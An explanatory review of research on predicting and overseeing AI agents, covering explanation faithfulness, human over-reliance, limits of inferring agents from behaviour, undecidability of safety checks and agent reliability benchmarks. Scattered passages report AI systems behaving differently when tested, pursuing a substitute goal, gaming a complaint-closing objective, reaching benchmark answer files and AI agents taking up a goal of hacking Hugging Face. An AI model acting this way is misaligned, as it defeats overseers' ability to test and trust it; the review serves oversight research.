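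Karvonen and colleagues suggest that much of their disagreement with Mayne and colleagues comes from the difference in tasks, and this seems right. A patient record contains about ten details, and the explanation names the ones that supposedly matter. If the changed record differs only in age, the observer can check whether the explanation mentioned age. An open-ended prompt may contain hundreds of possible causes, and the real one may be something no sensible person would think to mention, such as the name of an input or the order of a list. The model would have to identify that cause itself, but it usually gives a conventional reason instead.

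The type of change made to a question also matters. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that lets an observer predict their answers. Some tests removed a planted hint from the question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. Training raised the observer's accuracy by 35 points on these tests, but by only 2 points on more general changes to the question. Learning to admit to following a hint is much easier than learning to describe how it would treat a range of related questions, because the admission takes much the same form every time.

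A test can underrate or overrate an explanation depending on which observer uses it. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models, acting as observers, to predict how a second model would classify texts. The researchers chose texts so that the second model was right on exactly half, which meant that an observer that simply worked out the true category would score 50%. Yet observers that knew only the task and the names of the categories scored above 70% on several collections of texts, so they must have chosen the same wrong category as the second model in at least 40% of its mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

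Poché and colleagues suspect that these observers mainly solve the problem themselves, though they stress that this doesn't prove the explanations go unused. Explanations mattered more when the texts were hard to classify. When labels such as "Class_0" hid the category names, the best-scoring explanation merely revealed the hidden name and taught the observer nothing about how the model decides.

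Explanations look useless when an observer ignores them, so this shortcut could account for some of the missing gains among strong observers. It can't account for the gains that Mayne and colleagues found, or for why trained explanations made strong observers worse, because observers can't be misled by explanations they ignore. The positive results therefore seem sound for structured decisions with language models as observers. Only Hong and Roth's first study tested people, and the benefit there was close to zero.

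### From predicting an answer to checking it

Suppose the loan officer learns to predict the program perfectly because it refuses everyone under 25. To catch a wrongful refusal, she also has to know which young applicants would have repaid. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) was an early attempt to measure the ability to predict a model separately from the ability to catch its errors. Its experiments varied how many pieces of information a model used and whether people could see its workings, then measured how well people could predict the model, how far they departed from its predictions, and whether they detected its errors.

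People over-rely on a system when they accept its wrong answers, and under-rely on it when they reject its right ones. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own evidence. The aim is calibrated reliance. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, describes this as accepting correct output and overriding incorrect output case by case.

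Explanations can make people rely too much on an AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people problems from three datasets and an AI adviser that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this benefit. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

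Earlier studies had found that explanations improved decisions, but only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the two together. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 70%, for example, even a worthless explanation will improve the person's results if it persuades them to follow the AI's advice more often. Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to the people's, so better results would have required people to tell good advice from bad.

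People sometimes manage this. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, which is worse than if they had copied it every time. Those who also saw explanations written by a language model scored 72.5%. They accepted 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. These figures combine as follows:

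final accuracy = (0.60 × 0.892) + (0.40 × 0.475) ≈ 0.725

This is a success, although people still missed more than half of the AI's errors. Explanations may have worked here because an LSAT question contains nearly everything needed to answer it. A reader can compare each step of the explanation with the question and find the one that doesn't follow. An explanation of a medical prediction is harder to check, because the reader can't confirm from the text alone that a symptom raises the risk.

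Adding a human reviewer does not automatically make decisions more accurate. By the same calculation, if the AI were right 95% of the time and people kept the same habits, final accuracy would be about 87%, because reviewers would correct some of the few errors but overrule many more right answers. With these habits, review improves accuracy only while the AI is right less than about 81% of the time. People would probably adjust to a better AI, and catching one dangerous error may be worth overruling many harmless right answers.

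Showing people the underlying evidence may be more useful than giving them an argument. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people checked factual claims with an AI's help. They overwhelmingly named the evidence as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. They also found explanations helpful, particularly when the AI was correct or very confident. But these are people's opinions of what helped them, and Hong and Roth's volunteers showed that such opinions can differ greatly from measured gains.

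### Supervising an agent's work

AI agents take many steps, so they often display a record of their actions and reasoning for a supervisor to check. In three studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who read such a record missed small errors with large effects. Focusing on the agent's steps gave people useful context but could also give them a reason to trust a wrong result.

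The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The time saved is useful, but the extra confidence is dangerous if it leads a supervisor to approve a refund or a software change without checking it again.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied how supervisors miss errors. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect, a fault with no on-screen warning. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they did and how confident they felt. Participants were often highly confident when they missed a silent defect.

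Some ran only generic checks, and others produced no evidence that could have exposed the fault. A few saw such evidence but misread it. For example, an agent might write a refund program that pays twice when a customer returns two items on the same day. A supervisor who tests it with one ordinary return will see the correct amount and approve it. A more fluent explanation of the code won't help much unless it leads the supervisor to test two returns on the same day.

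Supervisors also use shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These habits are understandable, since nobody can reread every line a fast agent writes. But an agent can depart from its plan, and the tests may not cover the case that fails.

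Looking only at the finished result also has limits. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites an experiment by Wang and Wang in which a programming agent received human feedback based only on its visible output and never completed a full task. The reviewers could report that something was wrong but not where, because many different faults inside a program can produce the same wrong result.

A supervisor who can rerun the system can do what the experimenters did: change the input and see whether the decision changes. To find out why an agent refused a refund, for example, she can resubmit the claim with a different customer name or a smaller amount. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a model can test an edit directly instead of asking for a prediction. The test has to be repeated, because a model's answers vary from run to run, and it covers only the changes someone thinks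 to try. It also requires a situation that can be replayed safely, which rules out most of what a car does in traffic.

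## How far can past behaviour reveal what it will do in a new situation?

People who have to judge an autonomous system before it faces a new situation mostly rely on a record of what it did in other situations. It would be too dangerous to stage a motorway pile-up to see how a driverless car responds, or to give patients an untested combination of drugs to see what a medical program prescribes next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out mathematically how much can be proved from such a record.

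Bellot and colleagues start with an agent that has an internal model of the world and takes whichever action the model predicts will best serve its goal. An observer sees the situations, actions and results, but not the model. People already explain animals' behaviour by attributing beliefs to them. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and anyone who attributes that belief to it can guess how bears might respond to a warmer climate. Bellot and colleagues use "belief" in this sense, for any probability that follows from the agent's model, and make no claim about how the system works inside.

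Past behaviour is a limited guide to new situations because several internal models can fit the same behaviour. Suppose a car has slowed down at every zebra crossing. Its model may link danger to pedestrians or to white stripes, and either would explain its past behaviour. At a crossing where the paint has worn away, the car would slow down for a pedestrian only under the first model.

An observer can rule out a choice in a new situation if, under every internal model that fits the agent's past behaviour, the agent would prefer some alternative. The agent is weakly predictable in that situation if the observer can rule out at least one choice, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety, provided that the observer can rule out the dangerous choices.

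### Two models behind one medical record

In the main example, a medical agent chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Blood pressure is at one of two levels, and 40 of every 100 patients are at level 1. The agent is competent, meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of both treatments among these patients. It aims to maximise recoveries, so it prefers B, with 60 recoveries per 100 patients, to A, with 40.

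The hospital now wants to use the agent for patients who also take a second drug, which holds every patient's blood pressure at level 1. The table shows two internal models that match on the whole record but differ on the new patients.

| Recoveries per 100 patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| On record, among the 40 at level 1 | 20 | 40 |
| On record, among the 60 at level 0 | 20 | 20 |
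| Everyone fixed at level 1, first model | 20 | 80 |
| Everyone fixed at level 1, second model | 80 | 40 |

An agent with the first model would prescribe B to the new patients, and an agent with the second would prescribe A. The models can differ because hidden factors, such as fitness, may affect both a patient's blood pressure and chance of recovery. The record therefore doesn't show how the 60 patients at level 0 would have done if a drug had moved them to level 1.

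The second drug changes nothing for the 40 patients who were already at level 1, so their results carry over. The other 60 could all recover or all fail on either treatment. To find the smallest possible lead of B over A, assume the worst for B and the best for A:

smallest lead of B over A = 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

The same steps with the treatments exchanged give the smallest lead of A over B:

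smallest lead of A over B = 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8

Here 0.4 is the joint probability that a patient is at level 1 and recovers on B, 0.2 is the corresponding probability for A, and 0.6 is the probability that a patient is at level 0.

To rule out A, the observer would need B to have a positive lead in every model that fits the record. The value −0.4 means that in at least one such model A is better by 40 recoveries per 100 patients. The value −0.8 means that in another model B is better by 80. The agent could have either model, so the observer can exclude neither treatment. (With only two treatments, excluding one leaves one, so weak and strong predictability amount to the same thing.)

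Without the record, B's lead could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The record narrows that range to −0.4 to 0.8, which still includes zero, so either choice could be better. No cleverer analysis of the same record would settle which one is. Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever this test fails to exclude a choice, some model that fits the record makes that choice the better one.

Prediction is easier when the new situation was already common in the record. Suppose 90 of 100 patients had been at level 1, and 80 of those 90 recovered on B and 50 on A. Even if the other ten all failed on B and all recovered on A, B would still lead by 80 recoveries to 60, so the observer could rule out A.

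These bounds cover what can be proved, so they allow for every model that fits, however odd. The value of −0.4 requires a model in which all 60 patients recover on A once the second drug moves them to level 1, although only 20 of them recovered on A before. A doctor may find that far-fetched and bet that the agent will choose B. That could well be a good bet, but the agent's record alone would not justify it, because it also relies on the doctor's knowledge of medicine and a guess that the agent's model is similar.

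### What narrows the range

In the example, the agent and the observer both know exactly what the second drug does. Suppose instead that the agent learns only that blood pressure works differently in the new hospital, but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer then cannot rule anything out, however long the record is. The smallest lead of either treatment is −1, the same as with no record.

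Data from the new setting can help. Suppose the agent will treat an older population, in which 90% of patients are at level 1 instead of 40%, and both the agent and the observer know this. For patients at level 1, B's smallest possible lead rises from −1 to about −0.55, while A's stays at −1. The observer still can't rule out either treatment. However, this formula is cautious and may miss cases in which the agent is predictable.

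Observing the agent in several environments also narrows the range. If a new setting fixes both diet and blood pressure, and only 40 in 100 patients on the ordinary record have that combination, the results for the other 60 are unknown. If the observer also has records from a trial that fixed diet alone, perhaps 70 in 100 patients will have the right blood pressure, leaving only 30 unknown. For each treatment, the observer can use whichever environment gives the tightest bound, provided that the agent has learned the correct results in all of them.

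Knowing the causal structure, or which things influence which, also helps. The two medical models disagree because of hidden factors that affect both blood pressure and recovery. If fitness were the only such factor and the records included it, we could predict what happens to patients whom a drug moves to level 1 by looking at equally fit patients already at that level. Bellot and colleagues show that even a partial assumption of this kind gives strictly narrower bounds. But the assumption has to be true of the agent's model as well as of the world. They suggest telling the agent about the structure so that it can update its model, but the observer would still have to check whether it had.

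More observation is unlikely to be enough to predict what an agent will do in a new situation. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) finds that observing an agent's behaviour does not identify its internal model. An observer may recover a model that fits everything the agent did but is wrong about the real world. Testers have to probe the agent deliberately to find out what it predicts will follow from a particular action.

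Some of an agent's beliefs stay hidden even in familiar situations. An agent passes one test of fairness if, in its own model, an applicant would have had the same result as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any record of behaviour fits both an agent that passes this test perfectly and agents that fail it badly. A bank could therefore never show from a loan program's decisions alone that the program is close to fair in this sense. Beliefs about harm are less hidden, because we can use a record of behaviour to put limits on how much harm the agent expects its decisions to cause.

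### How competent the agent has to be

The medical calculation assumes that the agent has learned the effects of both treatments perfectly. If the agent's probabilities may be wrong by up to ten percentage points, the smallest leads fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. The agent may also choose imperfectly, ignoring small differences between treatments. The observer can then rule out a treatment only if the other one leads by more than the smallest difference the agent responds to. Both adjustments weaken the predictions, but the predictions still have some value.

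The observer also needs results for every choice, which is a harder requirement to meet. If the agent had only ever prescribed B, the observer would have no results for A to use in the calculation. Bellot and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the agent explored all the options before settling on one. This is plausible for a program in training, but less so for a finished product that the hospital observes only in normal use.

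A related theorem gives some support for assuming competence. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to handle a wide enough range of tasks must contain a model of its environment. But the proof covers only environments that the agent can observe completely, and it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem also implies that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Where the world is too complex to model well, as in city traffic, nobody can guarantee that the agent will cope with long tasks it hasn't met before. The assumption of competence is therefore weakest in the open environments where people most want to make predictions.

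### When the goal is also unknown

We can often infer what a dog believes because we know what it wants. If it runs to the kitchen, it probably expects to find food there. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are often unsure of both an AI system's goals and its beliefs, so its actions fit many combinations of the two.

Bellot and colleagues consider a mild version of this problem, in which the medical agent might pursue its own measure of health instead of the official one. Suppose at least 90% of patients who count as recovered by the official measure also count as recovered by the agent's. Of the 40 patients at level 1 who recover on B, at least 36 then count as recovered by the agent's measure. Every patient on A could also count as recovered by that measure, so B's lead over A could be as low as 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. A's lead over B could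 be as low as 0.18 − 1 = −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the measures are related, both figures fall to −1.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that this covers only substitute goals that correlate with the intended one. (Everitt and Richens co-wrote both papers.) They describe an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the agent may learn either to report whether the code is correct or to report what the engineer would say. The two goals produce identical answers in training, but different ones for code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that when training can't distinguish two such goals, it may produce an agent that performs perfectly in training and then competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

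An experiment suggests that beliefs can be hard to recover from actions even with plenty of data. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), agents kept to assigned motivations and belief systems over thousands of decisions, and researchers used neural networks to identify both from the agents' actions. Accuracy on belief systems stopped rising at 24%. How poor that is depends on how many belief systems there were to choose from. But a network about three times larger did worse, which suggests that the actions didn't contain the missing information. An agent that helps another, for instance, may be kind, expect a favour in return, or be building an alliance.

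The record may also be misleading because the system behaved differently while people were testing it. Being used without testers is then a new situation for it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that if a system can tell when it is being tested, good behaviour in a finite set of tests does not establish that its underlying aims are good.

Goals can also change during use. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the goal came from another AI agent, not a human. Predictions based on the task the operators had set would have assumed the wrong goal. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent's goal is known. Of their assumptions, this one seems the hardest to defend for today's AI agents, and it matters more than the exact accuracy of their models.

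### Predicting the win without the moves

People can sometimes predict the result of an agent's choices much better than the choices themselves. This idea is associated with the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Vinge once tried to write about a character far more intelligent than any human, and the editor John Campbell rejected the story, saying nobody could write it.

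*Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they had to give up predicting its exact moves when they built it. They still knew that it would try to win and that it was good at winning. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as we become more confident of a chess program's power, we become more sure of the game's result but less sure of the program's next move.

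Predicting a player's next move is different from predicting whether it will win. Suppose you estimate the probability of each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and a second machine picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. You then have the same expectations about the next move of both machines, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat the other one. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought was poor, it has probably found something you missed, whereas the same move from the random machine is probably a blunder.

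We can sometimes predict that a system will succeed without predicting how. Danks discusses AlphaGo's surprising 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. A spectator could reasonably have thought that move extremely unlikely and still expected AlphaGo to win, knowing only that it was trying to win and was very strong.

Bellot and colleagues make the same two assumptions, that the goal is known and the system is competent, and the argument fails without them. Unpredictability alone is not evidence of skill. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a system that is less competent than people overall but still surprises them because it searches among options they handle badly. When a driverless car does something odd on an unfamiliar road, the passenger can't tell whether it has detected a hazard or made a mistake. AlphaGo's earlier games were good evidence of its strength because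 the rules had stayed the same, but a car's record in dry weather is weaker evidence of how well it will drive in snow.

The argument also lets us predict only the result that the goal describes. If an AI agent's goal is to close complaints, we can expect a strong one to close them, but it might do so by solving the customers' problems, by paying every claim, or by making the process so tiresome that people give up. This is less of a problem in Go, where the goal covers nearly everything anyone cares about.

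At the other extreme, the argument fails in very simple games. A careful player of noughts and crosses already knows the best moves, so no program can surprise them with a better one.

### Can reading the code settle it?

Even an observer who can read a system's code cannot always avoid these problems. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. *Rice's Theorem* explains that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable.

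The theorem builds on the halting problem. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre, shows the connection with a program that does two things:

1. It runs a second program, which is harmless in itself.
2. If the second program stops, it does something unsafe.

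The whole program is unsafe exactly when the second program stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program is safe could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. Mathematicians have suspected for centuries that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. A million steps with the safe closed don't show that it will stay closed. Watching a program can confirm that it has broken a "never" rule, such as "never open the safe", but no method can confirm compliance for every program that complies with such a rule.

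Duties are even harder to check from past behaviour. If a refund agent must eventually answer every customer, an answer today doesn't show that the next customer will get one, and a long silence doesn't show that no answer will come. No general test can therefore confirm either compliance or a breach. A 24-hour deadline solves part of the problem, because once it passes, anyone can see whether the agent has replied to a given customer.

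### What undecidability leaves possible

CSER disputes the conclusion, which some people have drawn from arguments like these, that making a very advanced AI safe is mathematically impossible. It argues that Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, whereas engineers study particular programs. In the same way, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, and engineers have formally verified much more complicated software, including an operating system.

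This reply is correct about the theorem, but its practical force depends on CSER's further point that designers can build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. AI agents now commonly write and run their own code, and Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that this brings back the halting problem. An agent that runs a program and then takes a dangerous action if the program stops is a new form of CSER's example. Restricting the agent to approved tools doesn't remove the problem if one of them can run any code it receives, because the agent can pass the dangerous program to that tool as data.

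Real computers have limited memory, and their operators can stop a program after a set time. Safety then becomes decidable, at least for dangers that appear within those limits, because a checker could in principle go through everything the agent might do, but this can take a huge amount of work. Franco and Gershenson calculate that if an agent's memory holds ten entries with ten possible values each, a tester who can only run the agent may have to examine 10,000,000,009 situations in the worst case. Even if the tester can read the agent's description, the problem belongs to a class for which nobody knows a fast general method. Pérez-Acle finds that when programs have a time limit, a checker that is always right must sometimes run a program for nearly the whole limit.

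These are worst cases, and Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that ordinary programs seldom cause such trouble. Somebody has built most of the hard cases to defeat the checker, for example by writing a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. The simulations are therefore more reassuring for a company checking its own refund software than in situations where an attacker may be writing the instructions or the agent itself might produce code that gets past the check.

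A checker can also be useful even if it can't tell whether some programs are safe. It can approve only the programs it proves safe and refuse the rest, including some that are harmless. Pérez-Acle describes a version in which the checker must admit certain programs and refuse others, but may decide either way about those in between. Refusing a harmless program usually does much less harm than running a dangerous one.

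Engineers can also choose designs that are easy to check. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that although no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets its requirements, people can build systems that provably do by combining operations already proved sound. Model checking, which automatically searches every state a system can reach, works only if the design has few enough states to search. Learned parts remain difficult to check. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) notes that checking even a simple kind of neural network is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Proofs that individual systems are safe may not show that a group of them is safe, because agents that are safe alone can behave unsafely together, as Franco and Gershenson show.

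A refund agent could be limited to three actions: looking up an order, refunding up to 50 euros once per order, or passing the case to a person. The payment software can enforce the limit whatever the language model outputs, so engineers could prove, without predicting the agent's decisions, that no more than 50 euros is ever refunded on an order. They couldn't prove the same about an agent with a general programming tool and direct access to the bank account. But the restricted agent is less useful, because it has to pass every problem its designers didn't foresee to a person.

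## How consistently do today's AI agents behave, and can their failures be foreseen?

A refund agent that can never pay more than 50 euros may still pay one customer and refuse another with an identical claim. Language models can respond differently each time they run, so an agent that completes a task today may fail at it tomorrow. Consistency is how similar an agent's results and actions are when it repeats a task. People who delegate decisions also want to know in advance which tasks will go wrong. An agent that fails in a tenth of cases is much easier to use safely if people can recognise those cases than if the failures are random.

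Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the consistency and predictability of agents built on 15 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service by talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings or paying refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26.

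Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers switched off the randomness in the models' word choice where they could. Some variation remains even then, partly because a busy server groups its calculations differently from moment to moment. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the agents' tools fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its result from 0 to 100. Another language model then searched the records for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

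### The same task five times

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, then:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If four of five runs succeed, *p* is 0.8 and the task scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. If three succeed, it scores 0.04.

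One run that differs from the other four lowers the score from 1 to 0.36. This large drop is reasonable because an agent with a true success rate of 0.8 has only a 51% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and about an 11% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. With only five runs, the score also tends to be too high for an inconsistent agent. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on a task, all five runs will sometimes agree by luck, and the average score is 0.2 instead of 0.

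Two agents with the same accuracy can have very different consistency. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60% of its tasks and always fails the rest. Its consistency score is 1, and its owner can find out which tasks not to give it. Another agent solves each task in three out of five runs. Its accuracy is also 60%, but its consistency score is 0.04, and it could fail any task it is given.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team runs, lists outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87 for the 15 agents. An agent would score 0.84 if three-quarters of its tasks always ended the same way and, on each of the rest, one run in five ended differently from the other four. Even the better agents are therefore noticeably erratic.

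Outcome consistency is only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. An agent that succeeds in 95% of runs can't be very inconsistent, because only 5% of its runs end differently. An agent with overall accuracy *a* can't have a consistency score below (2a − 1)², which is 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0 at 50%. The four most accurate agents on Princeton's leaderboard also have the four highest consistency scores. The least accurate agent has the fifth-highest, because it solved only 17% of tasks and mostly failed the same ones every time.

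People who deploy agents usually care more about repeated success than repeated failure. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those that an agent solves every time, sometimes or never, and measures reliability as the share solved every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) makes a similar comparison for newer models on multi-stage analytical tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash got 54% of one group of 48 tasks fully correct at least once in three attempts, but only 31% in all three. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was steadier on another group, where it was right all three times on every task it got right at least once. On one type of task, though, 11 of the 13 agents got no task right in all three attempts.

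Agents can also reach the same result by different routes. Rabanser and colleagues compared the kinds of action an agent took in each run and the order in which it took them. On a scale where 1 means identical, the 15 agents scored 0.77 to 0.90 for the kinds of action and 0.58 to 0.78 for the order. The order can matter a great deal. For example, a refund agent that opens a customer's account before checking their identity has broken the rules, even if it pays the right amount.

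### What an agent's confidence is worth

An erratic agent would be less of a problem if its stated confidence showed which results to check. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. Discrimination is how well the confidence ratings separate successes from failures. In this invented example, two agents have the same results on five tasks but report different confidence:

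| Task | Result | Agent A's confidence | Agent B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 60% | 95% |
| 2 | Success | 60% | 95% |
| 3 | Failure | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | Success | 60% | 95% |
| 5 | Failure | 60% | 90% |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, because it reports 60% confidence on every task and succeeds on 60% of them. But since its ratings are all the same, they can't help its owner choose which results to check. Agent B is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 93%, but its owner could catch both failures by checking every result rated below 92%.

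Discrimination is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. Three successes and two failures make six pairs. Agent B's confidence is higher for the success in all six, so it scores 1. Agent A's confidence is tied in all six, so it scores 0.5, the same as random guessing. Statisticians call this score the AUROC. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination by averaging the squared gap between each confidence rating and the result, with success as 1 and failure as 0. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better, which gives Agent A 0.76 and Agent B about 0.67.

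The 15 real agents on Princeton's leaderboard have discrimination scores between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate agent solved 80% of the tasks but tied for the lowest score, so its owner could hardly use its confidence to find the 20% it failed.

Rabanser and colleagues group calibration and discrimination under "predictability", although the agent rates its confidence only after finishing the task. That rating can help a supervisor decide whether to review a draft, but it comes too late to stop a refund the agent has already paid. The researchers chose self-assessment because ordinary customers of these models can't see their internal calculations, and training a separate predictor requires labelled examples for each model.

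### What changed in two years

AI agents' overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while their accuracy rose steadily. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended and an agent can go wrong in more ways. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable.

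Calibration improved most clearly, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Outcome consistency showed little dependable improvement, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can find more ways to solve a problem, so its results vary more from run to run. Models that reason in writing before they answer were generally more reliable, but their reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy.

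On GAIA, discrimination stagnated, and in some of the newest models it got worse. It generally improved on τ-bench, but from almost nothing. For most models, discarding the τ-bench results with the lowest confidence raised accuracy no more than discarding results at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The τ-bench estimates are also rough because they come from 26 tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

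Robustness is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions change. Rewording the instructions with typos and abbreviations, while keeping their meaning, produced robustness scores from 0.76 to 0.96, depending on the model. An agent with a score of 0.76 that solved 50 tasks with the original wording would solve only 38 after the rewording. Several models lost much more accuracy on GAIA than on τ-bench, probably because slightly misreading a question can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search.

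Agents coped much better with failing tools than with changes in wording, which Rabanser and colleagues find counterintuitive. However, the fault test may have been too easy. The software gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, but according to its published outline, it then retried the failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only about 10% of the time, so agents would have had to deal with an error in only about 2% of calls.

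The overall score averages consistency, the Brier measure and robustness. Nearly every agent had high robustness, which narrows the differences between agents' averages, so the overall score is a poor guide to how much agents have improved. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts these measures but keeps them separate, and calls for setting minimum acceptable results before testing. That seems better for a bank, because an agent's tolerance of network errors can't make up for erratic decisions.

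Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the average because averaging would still give a high score to an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. The newest models broke fewer of the researchers' listed rules, and most violations were low or moderate in severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model.

### The limits of the measurements

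Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. Another scaffold might produce quite different results. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of measures is subjective and that the language model judging safety may be unreliable. They also switched off deliberate randomness, which some agents need to reach their best accuracy, so the agents may be less consistent in use than they were in the tests.

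The tests have needed corrections. An early version of the consistency formula gave 0 to every task whose five runs didn't all agree, until four readers pointed out the mistake. The researchers also found that agents could access the answers to GAIA questions in a file on the test computer or in copies online. They closed these loopholes, and the general trend remained in the final results. Benchmark errors can also make an agent look worse than it is. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer appears overconfident.

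These measures are useful as long as agents make mistakes, because two models with equal accuracy may fail in quite different ways. Some people object that the measures will become redundant as models improve, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

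The objection is strongest for consistency, which has to rise as accuracy approaches 100%. It is weaker for discrimination and severity. An agent that handles 10,000 refund claims a week with 99% accuracy still makes about 100 mistakes, and its owner needs to know whether anything distinguishes them from the correct decisions and how much damage they do. High accuracy on a benchmark also doesn't guarantee robustness, because customers will phrase their requests in ways the benchmark didn't include.

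A second objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. People who use an agent to brainstorm want different ideas each time. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest leaving out measures that don't suit the application. They also want stricter requirements for agents with more autonomy. An agent that unpredictably fails 10% of the time may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable where its decision is final.

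### Predicting success before the agent starts

Someone deciding whether to delegate a task needs to predict whether the agent will succeed. The experiments on human prediction showed that people do this poorly, but a statistical model can learn from thousands of past results which features of a task are associated with failure.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) set out a research programme for forecasting whether an AI system's outcome will be valid, meaning acceptable, for a particular user and task in particular circumstances. In one example, a self-driving car has an expected validity of 62.5% for a journey, averaged over the traffic and other conditions it might meet. A forecast for that day's conditions would be more useful to a passenger, because the journey may be nearly certain to succeed in light traffic and likely to fail in heavy traffic.

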